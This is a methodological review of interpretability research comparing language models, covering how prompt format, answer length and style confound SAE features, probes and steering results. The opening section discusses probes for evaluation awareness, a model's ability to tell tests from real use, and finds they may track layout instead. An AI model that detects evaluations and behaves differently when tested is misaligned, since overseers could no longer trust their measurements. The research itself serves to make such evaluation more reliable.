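Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers often look for it by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate benchmark questions from user requests. The two also differ in layout, so the probe could succeed by detecting layout instead of evaluation awareness.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied a prompt's format separately from whether it was a test. A probe on the last token of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests of similar length. It then classified as tests 94.5% of the user requests that another model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, but none of the opening lines from a conversational test. Rewriting the requests in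 an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect.

The rewriting model had filled in an answer in some of the first rewrites, and the probe classified only 55% to 70% of multiple-choice rewrites as tests. After Devbunova removed these answers, the figure rose to 94% or 95%. The probe read only the last token, so it may have been reacting to whether the prompt ended with an empty answer field.

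Training on all four kinds of prompt cut the error on rewritten requests to 7.2%, and the new probe recognised every line from the conversational test. But the training and test prompts came from the same four sources, so even with the formats balanced, the probe may have learned to recognise the sources instead of the purpose of a prompt.

Nayan and colleagues used Devbunova's prompts to study individual features in Gemma-3-1B-Instruct. They ranked SAE features by the difference in mean activity between evaluation prompts and user requests, then examined the vocabulary tokens linked to each feature's direction. Most of the features with large differences appeared to reflect formatting. The researchers considered feature 15800 the one interpretable exception, because its top tokens included words for "statement" in English, Hindi and Spanish.

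Their averages for three of the features allow a check across formats. In this table, the figures for user requests average an ordinary and a formally worded version:

| Feature | Benchmark layout, evaluation | Benchmark layout, user requests | Free layout, evaluation | Free layout, user requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 547 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 44.6 | 30.2 |
| 15800 | 12.3 | 1.6 | 0.04 | 1.1 |
| 134 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 49.3 | 40.6 |

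Feature 547 had the largest overall difference in favour of evaluation prompts, but the entire difference comes from the free layout. Even in that layout, formal wording can produce a similar rise: the feature averages 13.8 on ordinary requests and 46.6 on their formal versions. Nayan and colleagues describe the feature as responding to question-and-answer scaffolding, which is hard to reconcile with its very low activity on benchmark layouts.

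Feature 15800, the interpretable exception, is far more active on real benchmark questions than on requests in the same layout, so it isn't simply a layout feature. But in the free layout the difference reverses. The feature might be responding to some questions in MMLU, one of the benchmarks used, that ask whether "Statement 1" and "Statement 2" are true. Only feature 134 is more active on evaluation prompts in both layouts.

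This analysis compares two classes of prompt in one small model, and Nayan and colleagues call it exploratory. A researcher comparing two models could make the same table for each feature on her list, with models A and B in place of evaluation and use.

The study also provides evidence that not every internal difference is due to format. A probe trained on the original oversight questions kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten ones, even when the rewriting reduced Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. However, several of the rewrites only add text before or after a question, so the probe could still use the words that separated the two classes in the original questions.

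### An audit across templates and answer orders

Nourbakhsh and colleagues built format checks into the search for features. They took questions from eight datasets and showed each one in three templates:

- a "Question:" label, options marked "A." and the cue "Answer:"
- the instruction "Choose the best answer.", options marked "(A)" and the cue "The correct option is"
- an "Options:" label, options marked "A:" and the cue "Final answer:"

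They also kept the original order of the answers and added three permutations, so that the correct answer appeared under different letters. Combining these four orders with three ways of asking for a response gave about 1.47 million prompts.

Each feature received four scores, for its dependence on the template, the correct letter, the order of the answers, and the topic or text. The template score is the share of variance in activity that the template explains, after subtracting the feature's average activity across templates for the same question and answer order. For example, if a feature's activity on one question is 2, 2 and 8 in the three templates, subtracting the average of 4 leaves −2, −2 and 4. If every question gives this pattern, the template explains all of the remaining variance and the score is 1.

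Nourbakhsh and colleagues converted each score to a percentile among the features tested in the same setting, and used the highest of the four percentiles as the feature's artefact risk. To pass, a feature needed that risk to be at or below 0.80 in every setting that contributed to its ranking. It also had to meet other conditions, such as predicting errors in at least two datasets. Of 81,304 candidates from positions that don't require knowing the right answer, 2,205 (2.7%) passed.

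Exceeding the limit does not show that format contaminated the other 97% of features. Percentiles only rank features against each other, so a fifth of features exceed 0.80 on any one score even if format hardly affects any of them. If the four rankings were independent, only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of features would stay below the limit on all four in a single setting, and fewer would in several settings.

The researchers got a more informative result when they adapted a rival method, HalluSAE, which another team had designed to find features that predict false answers. Of the 711 features its classifier used, 679 (95.5%) exceeded the limit in every setting where the method had selected them. When each setting was counted separately, the share was 98.9%, compared with about 59% if the four rankings were independent. So the method seems to favour features that depend on format or topic. Part of the excess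 may come from how often these features are active. The median feature was active on 58% of prompts, compared with about 0.13% for the features Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose to test at the same position.

The selected features had passed the screen, but their effects were not reliably stable. Changing them within the question or the options moved the model's preference between the right answer and the strongest wrong one more than changing random features did. However, the direction of the change was not detectably more consistent across templates and answer orders than it was for random features. The screen measures whether a feature's activity depends on format, and the effect of changing the feature can depend on format even when its activity does not.

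### A case where the template mattered little

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for features in an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model that indicate whether a question is answerable. The search used passages from SQuAD, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. The best features identified answerable questions with about 80% accuracy. The researchers then tried five variants of the prompt template, and neither the features nor a probe on the full activations was sensitive to the change.

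This is good evidence that a feature can persist when the prompt is reworded, but the variants are mild. They replace "Passage:" and "Question:" with labels such as "Excerpt:" and "Inquiry:", and reword the instruction. They all keep the same order of instruction, passage and question, with a colon after each label. None removes the chat template or adds lettered options, the changes most likely to affect a base model and a chat model differently.

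The same features transferred unevenly to other datasets and performed poorly on yes/no questions. Stability across templates therefore doesn't show that a feature represents answerability in general, but it suggests that a researcher may not need dozens of nearly identical templates and would learn more from a few that differ substantially.

### Separating format from content

A sensible design puts every problem into several formats and runs both models on all of them. For a base model and its chat version, the formats should include plain text and the chat template. For two chat models with different templates, they should include both templates and plain text. If the problems are multiple-choice, the formats should also vary the answer letters and the final cue. Processing a prompt takes much less compute than generating a long answer, so the extra formats add little compute if the researcher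 measures features on the prompt alone.

As with repeated runs of a question, the researcher should average the results across formats for each problem before calculating p-values. It also helps to pool activity twice, once over the whole prompt and once over only the words of the problem, which are the same in every format. A feature that distinguishes the models only when activity is pooled over the whole prompt depends on the layout tokens, although it may still carry information about the problem that the model has gathered at those tokens.

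Content-free prompts measure the effect of the format directly by keeping the markers, labels and cue but replacing the problem with filler. Unlike the matched control prompts described earlier, they remove the subject altogether. Suppose the gap between the models on a feature is 0.30 for algebra in the chat template and 0.27 for filler in the same template. Only 0.03 of the gap then depends on having algebra in the prompt.

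A chat model may treat the filler "N/A" as an incomplete request, and one of the chat-only features that Minder and colleagues found detects when the user has left out information. Using several fillers, including complete sentences on unrelated subjects, would show whether the gap comes from the layout or from the oddness of an empty question.

Finally, she should report how many of the listed features still pass, with the same model ahead, when the format changes. This number needs a baseline, because some features will drop out on any new set of problems. Suppose her list has 40 features from the chat template. On new problems in the same template, 30 pass again, but only 12 pass when those problems are in plain text. Of the 28 features lost in plain text, 10 would have been lost without any change of format, and she should attribute the other 18 losses to the template.

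## Length and style of the answers

Two models can write answers of very different lengths to the same prompt, and length alone can put a feature on the list. Suppose a feature is active on a share q of tokens. If tokens are independent, the probability that it is active at least once in an answer of T tokens is

1 − (1 − q)ᵀ.

Kempf and colleagues measured mean answer lengths of 68.1 tokens for the Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and 495.8 tokens for the original. If the feature is active at the same rate per token in both models, with q = 0.001, it appears in about 7% of answers of the shorter length and 39% of answers of the longer one, a sixfold difference.

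Answer length affects any score that counts the answers on which a feature's maximum is above zero. The gap between short and long answers is largest for features active on about one token in 215, which would be active in 27% of the short answers and 90% of the long ones. A feature active on one token in 20 is active in nearly every answer of either length, so its gap is only 3 percentage points. Ranking by activation frequency therefore favours moderately rare features, whatever they respond to. Real features are often active in runs of neighbouring tokens, which reduces the gap but doesn't remove it. If the feature with q = 0.001 is active in runs of ten tokens, it appears in roughly 0.7% of the short answers and 5% of the long ones.

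Length seldom appears directly in a list of features. In the Qwen comparison, the SAE-based method missed that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter. Only the pipeline in which a language model compares the answers reported this difference. The judge found this hypothesis applicable to 82.6% of the held-out prompts, and it identified the right model in 94.2% of those cases. For the Gemma model organism, the SAE-based method did report shorter answers, but it combined this with an observation about the end-of-text marker.

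The researcher should therefore record the length of every answer. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) found that its indicators of hidden reasoning depended substantially on length. It adjusted them for length, but could not adjust the results of a pilot experiment that lacked length records.

### Correcting for length

Mean pooling is the easiest correction for answer length. A feature with an activity of 4 on 1% of tokens has a mean of 0.04 in an answer of any length. But mean pooling distorts the comparison for features that respond to something that happens once per answer, such as announcing the result. If such a feature has an activity of 8 on one token and zero elsewhere, its mean is 0.12 over 68.1 tokens and 0.016 over 495.8. The feature looks seven times as active in the model with the shorter answers, although both models announce the result once.

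Averaging also favours features that persist across many tokens, such as those for the topic, over features specific to single tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses this effect by training SAEs on activations averaged over a span of text. Mean pooling averages feature activities after the SAE has computed them, but it dilutes brief events in a similar way.

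Adding up the activity instead of averaging it has the opposite problem in a comparison of two models, because the sum grows in proportion to length. At equal rates per token, the sum would be 7.3 times as large for the original Qwen model as for the fine-tuned one. In document search, *Latent Terms* (2026) got slightly better results from sums than from maximums, probably because a maximum discards repeated weaker activity.

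The researcher could truncate every answer to its first 68 tokens, which makes the 7% and 39% equal. But those tokens may hold all of a short answer, while in a long one they may only restate the problem. If the model with longer answers checks its result at the end, truncation removes the check.

Length matching keeps whole answers but discards those without a partner of similar length, which can leave very few. When *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) matched reasoning prompts with factual-recall prompts of nearly identical length, only 20 usable examples remained. With two models, the remaining answers would also be unusual, because they would be the terse model's longest and the verbose model's shortest. If models write more on harder problems, the terse model's matched answers may come from harder problems than the verbose model's. Matching only answers to the same problem avoids this but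 leaves even fewer pairs.

Regression keeps all the answers and estimates how much of a measurement can be predicted from their length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) used it to compare six pairs of models, each made up of a reasoning model and an ordinary instruction-tuned model. They followed the activation at a given layer from token to token as the model wrote, and measured directness, the distance between the first and last activations divided by the length of the path between them. Length alone tends to make a path less direct. In a random walk, directness falls from about 0.1 after 100 steps to 0.025 after 1,600.

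For each model and layer, they fitted

directness = a + b × log(length) + remainder

and analysed the remainder. On competitive programming problems, the median correlation between difficulty and directness in the reasoning models was −0.73 before the correction and +0.41 after it. Harder problems had seemed to produce less direct paths only because the models wrote more about them. The corrected median for the ordinary models was −0.04, so the two types of model did differ on programming. The difference was much smaller in mathematics (+0.05 and −0.11) and nearly absent on logic puzzles (+0.26 and +0.24).

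These results concern paths instead of features, but a feature's total activity could mislead in the same way. Regression also has a weakness when the answer lengths barely overlap. If model A's answers end by 150 tokens and model B's start at 300, we can't tell from the data how active a feature would be in A's answers at B's length. The correction then depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Gjølbye and colleagues found that some alternative corrections gave less stable results for directness in their data.

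### Style

Kempf and colleagues found typeset equations in 11.1% of the newer Gemini release's answers and 5.2% of the older one's, in addition to the increase in tables mentioned earlier. Both methods detected the tables. The language-model pipeline reported that the newer release uses tables to present organised information, while the feature-based method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw a table in plain text. Three language models rated how abstract these descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 3.0 for the first and 1.33 for the second.

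The lower-level description is less useful to someone choosing between the releases, but it is harder to mistake for a skill. The description of the equations is easier to misread. The feature-based method reported more mathematical symbols, units and formatting in technical answers, which looks like a habit of presentation when the requests are ordinary. But the same features would be active in most answers to a set of algebra problems, where they could easily be mistaken for mathematical ability.

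Giving both models the same text doesn't entirely remove style. Kempf and colleagues had one model write answers, ran both models on each answer, and looked for tokens where their predictions disagreed most. The score for each token was

disagreement = KL / (H₁ + H₂).

KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two models' predictions are, and H₁ and H₂ measure how uncertain each model is. Dividing by the uncertainty keeps the search from selecting positions where neither model has a clear preference. Each model wrote 20 short continuations from each selected token. The continuations differed mostly in formatting and minor wording. In one example, all 20 from the newer release opened an equation with double dollar signs, and all 20 from the older release used single ones.

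Comparing two models on the same text removes differences in what has already been written, but the models may still predict different continuations. For example, the activity of a feature that promotes headings can differ between the models just before a point where only one of them would insert a heading. This difference counts as a model effect rather than a text effect, even though it concerns only layout.

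The researcher can reduce style differences by asking both models for plain prose without headings, tables or typeset equations. If their scores still differ, she can look for features in those answers. She could also have a third model rewrite both sets of answers in one style before models A and B read them, but that model might also correct mistakes. Style-controlled leaderboard scores adjust only the models' ranking, so they don't change the list of features.

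### Separating length from accuracy with transcoder adapters

Training a model to reason at length usually changes the accuracy, length and style of its answers together. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest experimental attempt so far to separate length from accuracy. It compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version trained on worked answers from the reasoning model R1.

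Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. A transcoder adapter is a small network of sparse features that runs beside the base model's MLP and learns to supply what training changed:

base MLP output + adapter output ≈ reasoning model's MLP output

The researchers placed an adapter with 8,192 features at each of the 28 layers, or about 229,000 features in all. Everything outside the MLPs came from the reasoning model. They trained the adapters to match the reasoning model's activations and predictions, with a penalty on feature activity. The training text was 50,000 reasoning transcripts from another model, QwQ-32B.

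A crosscoder describes everything in both models, so the researcher must then search its features for differences. An adapter's features describe only the change in the MLPs, so she doesn't have to separate shared features from exclusive ones. However, the base model may already represent whatever activates an adapter feature. The feature shows that the reasoning model does something new with it.

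To check that the important changes were in the MLPs, Hu and colleagues replaced the reasoning model's MLPs with the base model's. Without the adapters, this hybrid's answers averaged about 1,200 tokens and showed little sign of long reasoning. With them, its answers were as long as the reasoning model's, and it typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training.

A language model then sorted a sample of 7,000 features by the text that activated them and the words they promoted. It classified about 48% as general language, 37% as technical content in mathematics, science or code, and 8.6% as specific to reasoning behaviour, such as self-correction. Hu and colleagues suggest that much of the training's effect may come from domain knowledge, though they call the counts a rough measure. The transcripts were 71% mathematics and 21% code, so technical features had many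 chances to appear. The counts also give every feature equal weight, although a small group of features can have a large effect.

One such group produces hesitation words. On a competition problem, a model with the adapters correctly concluded that the answer was 70, yet its most likely next word was "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced this prediction mostly to features that promote hesitation words, which depended partly on other features active on the prompt's formatting tokens. They found no meaningful contribution from the number 70 or from any adapter feature for verification or uncertainty. At least in this case, the model's "Wait" did not come from detecting a problem with its answer.

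They then searched all the adapters for both kinds of feature:

- 4,812 hesitation output features, with "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten words they promote most
- 811 template features, with at least 80% of their strongest activity at one fixed position in the chat template

The hesitation output features and the template features together make up about 2.4% of the adapter features. Removing the output features reduced the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 1.5 per 1,000 tokens, and removing the template features as well reduced it to 0.5. Average length fell from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. The drop from removing the output features is unsurprising, since the researchers chose them for promoting such words. Adding features to the hybrid is a stronger test. Adding only the template features produced 0.2 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens, and adding only the output features produced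 1.5, but adding both produced 8.2 and made the answers longer. Adding or removing even 50,000 random features had smaller effects.

Removing both groups shortened answers by more than half across four benchmarks but had a much smaller effect on accuracy. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, answers shrank from 7,200 to 3,200 tokens and accuracy didn't change. Accuracy also didn't change on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 or the science questions of GPQA Diamond. On AIME25, the hardest of the three mathematics sets, it fell from 26% to 20%.

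The fall on AIME25 could be due to chance. The set has only 30 questions, and the model answered each one ten times. If all 300 answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.4 percentage points, and the fall would be less than two standard errors. Some of the other sets are also small, so it is hard to rule out losses of a few points on them.

Hu and colleagues also tested the reasoning model itself, with an extra adapter that partly cancelled the selected features. They used a strength of −0.5 because −1 made the output incoherent. The answers again became shorter, with a slight drop in accuracy. Testing the reasoning model directly matters because the adapters only approximate it, and the ones used in these tests sometimes fell into repetition. On AIME25, the researchers had to cut off 17.7% of the adapters' answers for this reason, but none of the reasoning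 model's. The study covers one small model trained on another model's answers, so the result may not hold for models trained by reinforcement learning.

### Confound or means

If training made the model wordier and separately improved its algebra, answer length is a confound, and the researcher should hold it fixed. But if the model solves more problems because longer answers give it room to try a second method, holding length fixed removes the effect she wants to explain.

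Suppose model B solves 70 of 100 problems with no limit on length and model A solves 50, but both solve 50 when limited to 500 tokens. The limited comparison shows no capability gap, although B solves more problems when it can write longer answers. Statisticians would call length a mediator here, because the choice of model affects the length of the answers, which in turn affects how many problems are solved.

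The strongest evidence that writing out the reasoning can help comes from models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes on five benchmarks, eight times per problem. The models failed more than half the time on about 37% of problems with reasoning off, and on about 14% with it on. The weights were identical in both modes, so the improvement must have come from the extra text.

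The benefit of reasoning varies a lot between models and tasks. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that switching reasoning on added 12.74 percentage points for GPT-5.4 on multiple-choice questions but only 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026), Qwen3-8B with reasoning on used roughly 11,000 tokens per answer and 32,000 per correct answer, which implies an accuracy of about 34%. With reasoning off, it used 1,900 and 8,100, which implies about 23%. Reasoning therefore added around 11 points but used nearly six times as many tokens.

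Other experiments show that models can do without much of the text. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, prevented three reasoning models from writing words such as "wait", "hmm" and "however". On three sets of competition mathematics, the answers became 13% to 31% shorter. Accuracy rose in some cases and never fell by more than three points. But when the researchers made Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning on AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 81% to 25%. In one example they examined, the model still checked its work without the blocked words, so checking does not depend on those words.

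The same word can be useful at one point in an answer and wasteful at another. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) analysed four occurrences of "wait" in a single answer. One near the beginning led the model to discover it had misread the problem. Another, more than 1,200 tokens later, led it to question a step it had already confirmed, which used about 700 tokens. They also trained models to write less. Qwen-8B's answers on MATH-500 shrank from an average of 4,412 tokens to 1,008, while accuracy fell from 89.2% to 88.6%. The model evidently didn't need all that text to solve the problems, although the training used mathematics problems and may also have improved its mathematics.

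The adapter results fit both readings, for different parts of the answer. On three benchmarks, the text that the hesitation features add seems to be a side effect, since the model remains accurate without it. On AIME25, some of this text may be useful, which would make sense if a second attempt matters more on harder problems. The shortened answers still average 3,500 tokens, almost three times the length of the hybrid's, and the results don't show that the model could solve the problems without this remaining text.

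A hesitation feature can differ between the models and make answers longer while contributing little to the score. Adjusting for length might correctly remove it from a researcher's list of features. But the same adjustment could also remove a feature that makes the model try another method, because that feature works by making the answer longer.

### Comparisons that can tell them apart

Giving both models the same fixed token budget tests whether the gap in scores depends on length. The researcher has to enforce the budget, because models don't reliably keep to a requested length. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a request for 256 tokens of reasoning produced 433. A high limit may also have little effect. The medium-setting configurations in *ReasonLab* used only 7% to 20% of their budget, so the researcher should report the tokens used as well as the limit.

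A strict length limit can itself create a gap by cutting off a model that normally writes more. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.23% with an average of about 6,066 tokens and 53.48% with a limit of 1,024. The drop shows that the model needs room to finish, but not that long answers made it better than ordinary Phi-4, which scored 78.92% with about 379 tokens.

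Results at a single token budget can also be misleading. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared a model's normal reasoning with a prompt that skips it. At 700 tokens on AMC23, skipping the reasoning scored 51.3 and normal reasoning scored 28.9. At around 3,500 tokens, normal reasoning did better when each method had one attempt per problem. It is better to plot accuracy at several budgets and to make the model give its best answer when it reaches each limit.

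If model B keeps its lead at every budget, longer answers can't be the whole explanation. If the lead appears only at large budgets, length probably contributes to it, and features that lengthen the answer should remain candidates. However, comparing the models' scores across budgets doesn't identify which features are responsible.

In a same-text comparison, both models read the same number of tokens, so length can't cause the feature difference. But neither model writes an answer, so the comparison can't show whether writing more would have improved the score. A feature that makes model B continue after its first result may differ little between the models when they read an answer by model A that stops there, even if continuing is why B solves more problems.

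Removing the feature connects it to both length and accuracy. There are four possible results:

| Length after removal | Accuracy after removal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | The feature lengthens answers without helping on these problems |
| Falls | Falls | Length may be the means, or the feature may help in another way too |
| Unchanged | Falls | The feature helps in a way that doesn't depend on total length |
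| Unchanged | Unchanged | The feature isn't necessary for either |

When removing a feature lowers both accuracy and answer length, the researcher can test whether the shorter answers explain the drop in accuracy. She leaves the feature in place and limits each answer to the length it had after the removal. If accuracy falls just as far, the loss of length is enough to explain the result. If accuracy doesn't fall, removing the feature lowered it in some other way. Steering that raises both accuracy and length leaves the same ambiguity, and limiting the steered answers to their original length would help resolve it.

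On AIME25, she would leave the hesitation features in the adapters and limit the answers to the lengths they had when those features were removed. A fall from 26% to about 20% would suggest that the missing text mattered, while a score near 26% would suggest that the features contribute something besides length. She would need more than 30 questions to tell these results apart. The opposite test, forcing the model without the features to keep writing, is harder to interpret. Althoubi cites research in which models became less accurate when made to reason past their natural stopping point, so the added tokens might not be as useful as the ones they replace.

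## Testing whether a feature carries the capability

Suppose a feature labelled "checking a result" remains on the researcher's list after she has controlled for format, length and style. She still doesn't know whether it responds to checking, or whether it helps model B solve more problems. Most of the evidence on how to test such claims comes from studies of reasoning features, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Some researchers report features that trigger reasoning and raise scores, while Ma and colleagues tested hundreds of candidates and found none that reliably tracked reasoning.

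### Criteria and candidates

Ma and colleagues call something a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three conditions:

- It is reliably active on text that contains reasoning, and much less active on other text.
- It stays inactive on text that has no reasoning but contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- Its activity stays about the same when someone rewrites a passage in other words and keeps the logic.

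To find candidate features, they sampled 1,000 texts from each of three sources: worked reasoning on hard mathematics problems, worked reasoning on general questions, and ordinary web text. They recorded each feature's maximum activity in each 64-token passage, ranked the features by Cohen's d between reasoning and web text, and kept the top 100. They did this for 22 configurations, which differ in the model, the layer, the reasoning collection or the ranking rule. In the 14 main configurations, the average d of the top 100 ranged from 0.68 to 1.04.

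A high d shows only that a feature meets the first condition. Solutions to math problems also differ from web pages in subject and tone, so features for mathematical prose could easily reach the top 100.

### Inserting trigger words

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active, then inserted a few of them into the web text. They tried three tokens at the start, three spread through the passage, and three in place of random words. They also tried short phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually come before them. If a feature represents reasoning, inserting "wait" into a passage about gardening shouldn't activate it much.

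In the 14 main configurations, the inserted words raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the candidates with at least a small effect (d ≥ 0.2). Over all 22 configurations, the range was 43% to 96%. Large effects (d ≥ 0.8) were less common, occurring for 23% to 66% of candidates in the main configurations and for at most 8% in two older Gemma 2 models.

The small effects are weak evidence against a feature carrying the capability. Each feature is scored by its largest effect across at least six ways of inserting the words, which makes a d of 0.2 easier to reach. Suppose a feature has a d of 0.9 between reasoning and web text, and inserting the words into web text raises its activity by a d of 0.25. If the spread is similar in both comparisons, the words reproduce only about a quarter of the difference between reasoning and web text.

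### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues put the candidates that inserted words had not activated through a harder test. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a feature's top tokens and some passages that activated it, and asked for a hypothesis about what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- False positives are passages without reasoning that activate the feature to more than half of its maximum on the reasoning text.
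- False negatives are paraphrases of its most activating passages that keep the reasoning but bring the feature below 5% of that maximum.

If the maximum is 20, a false positive must exceed 10 and a false negative must stay below 1. Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature and could stop once it had three false positives and three false negatives.

None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations passed, and Gemini's verdict was high-confidence for 236 of them. Another 117 features from three additional models also failed. Many of the features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

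These counterexamples show that the label "reasoning" is too broad, but they come from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often a feature misfires on ordinary text. A feature could be right on 99% of natural passages and still fail this test. Running the same search on a feature whose meaning nobody disputes, such as one for French text, would be a useful control. If Gemini can find counterexamples for that feature too, failing the test is weak evidence of a problem specific to reasoning features.

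### Why a sparse dictionary may favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect features for cue words. They suppose that a model's activation during reasoning is

h = a × v₁ + b × g.

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that appears in most reasoning, such as the word "wait", and a is the cue's strength. The vector g contains everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It is random and spreads evenly over the directions v₂ to v_k. Its average squared length is 1, so b sets the strength of the varying part. All k directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

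The dictionary is ideal, with one feature per direction. The feature activities z₁ to z_k are the numbers that minimise

‖h − (z₁v₁ + … + z_k v_k)‖² + λ × (|z₁| + … + |z_k|),

where λ is the size of the sparsity penalty. The penalty moves every activity towards zero by λ/2, and any activity smaller than that becomes zero. The cue therefore keeps a strength of a − λ/2, as long as a is larger than λ/2. For the varying part, the theorem limits the share of the average squared size that survives:

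E[z₂² + … + z_k²] / b² ≤ √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b).

E is the average over the random vector g. If λ/b is 0.5, the limit is about 0.48 for 16 varying directions and 0.05 for 64. The true shares are even lower, about 0.15 and 0.01, according to an exact formula in the proof. A cue as strong as the whole varying part (a = b) keeps (1 − 0.25)² ≈ 0.56 of its squared size in both cases.

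The difference arises because the varying part's strength is spread across many directions. With 16 directions, the typical activity in each is b/4, which is the amount the penalty subtracts. With 64, it is b/8, so the penalty removes nearly all of it.

Limiting the number of active features, which helped with shrinkage in crosscoders, doesn't solve this problem. Ma and colleagues prove that if only K features can be active, the surviving share of the varying part is at most

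K × (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2) / (k − 1).

With four active features and 1,024 varying directions, that is about 7%.

The theorem assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If a model used the same direction every time it checked a step, whatever the wording, that direction would behave like v₁ and the dictionary would keep it. The theorem explains how an SAE could miss reasoning that is spread over many directions, but whether models represent reasoning this way is an empirical question. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as a motivation for their experiments, and acknowledge that the experiments don't rule out reasoning spread across many features, or features that respond partly to cues and partly to reasoning.

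### Applying the results to two models

These experiments compare kinds of text within one model, so extending their results to a pair of models is an inference. The inference is most plausible for an own-output comparison between a reasoning model and an ordinary one. Only the reasoning model's answers are full of "wait" and "let me check", so features for these phrases will probably rank high. In a same-text comparison, the words alone can't produce a gap, but they might still activate these features more strongly in model B than in model A.

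A researcher can easily adapt the insertion test by inserting the checking feature's top words into model A's answers and having model B read them. Suppose the feature is active in 40% of B's own answers and, before the insertion, in 12% of A's answers when B reads them. If the second figure rises to 38% after the insertion, those words are enough to produce nearly all of the text effect. If it rises only to 15%, the feature is responding to something else in B's answers.

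### Steering a reasoning model

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found features that appear to improve reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model distilled from R1. They picked ten words characteristic of R1's reasoning and scored each of 65,536 SAE features by how strongly its activity was concentrated around these words. Features active around only a few of the ten scored lower. From the top 200, they selected by hand 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

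They then steered the model with each of the 46 on MATH-500. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. They tested the nine best on further benchmarks, along with one feature that shortened the answers. Their results for three of the features, with the average length of the reasoning in thousands of tokens, were:

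| Feature added | AIME 2024 | Length | MATH-500 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 12.4 | 93.2% | 3.9 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 12.0 | 95.0% | 3.6 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 14.7 | 95.4% | 4.1 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 14.1 | 94.0% | 4.7 |

Galichin and colleagues summarise the AIME results as a gain of 13.4 points with reasoning 18.5% longer, but these figures come from different features. Feature 4395 produced the longer reasoning and gained only 3.4 points. Feature 61104 produced the 13.4-point gain with reasoning slightly shorter than normal, so longer reasoning can't explain that gain.

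The gain on AIME 2024 could partly come from chance. The benchmark has 30 questions, so the gain is four questions, and it is the best result among several features. All seven features in the published results beat the unsteered model on AIME, including the one chosen for shortening answers. They may all help, or the unsteered run may have been unlucky, since all seven comparisons use the same one. The gains on MATH-500 are partly circular because the researchers used that benchmark to choose the features. Steering with random features at the same strength would be a better baseline.

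Galichin and colleagues also compared the reasoning model with its base model, which bears more directly on model diffing. They used the stage-wise method described earlier, adding reasoning text and the reasoning model in both orders. They counted a feature as present if the SAE contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Of the 46 features, none were present at the start or after adding only the reasoning model, and 4% were present after adding only the reasoning text. After adding both, 60% were present in one order and 51% in the other.

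This is good evidence that the features depend on more than the text, since the base model processed the same kind of reasoning and its SAE learned hardly any of them. But fine-tuning may have rotated directions that the base model already had, as Galichin and colleagues acknowledge. Repeating the count for features unrelated to reasoning, such as those for punctuation, would help test this. If most of those also fell below 0.7 in the base model, the 4% would reflect a general change in the activations. The final stage also had two rounds of SAE training, while the base model's reasoning stage had one.

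### Setting off reasoning with one feature

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) looked for a feature that makes a model start reasoning. The researchers gave six models 1,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, once asking for a direct answer and once for step-by-step reasoning. They compared SAE features at the first token of the answer, steered the most promising ones individually, and kept those that improved performance.

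Adding the chosen feature at only the first token raised the share of new GSM8K problems that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved when asked for a direct answer from 24.5% to 73.3%. The model solved 79.3% when asked to reason step by step. The steered answers averaged 83 tokens, compared with 17 for direct answers without steering and 234 for step-by-step ones.

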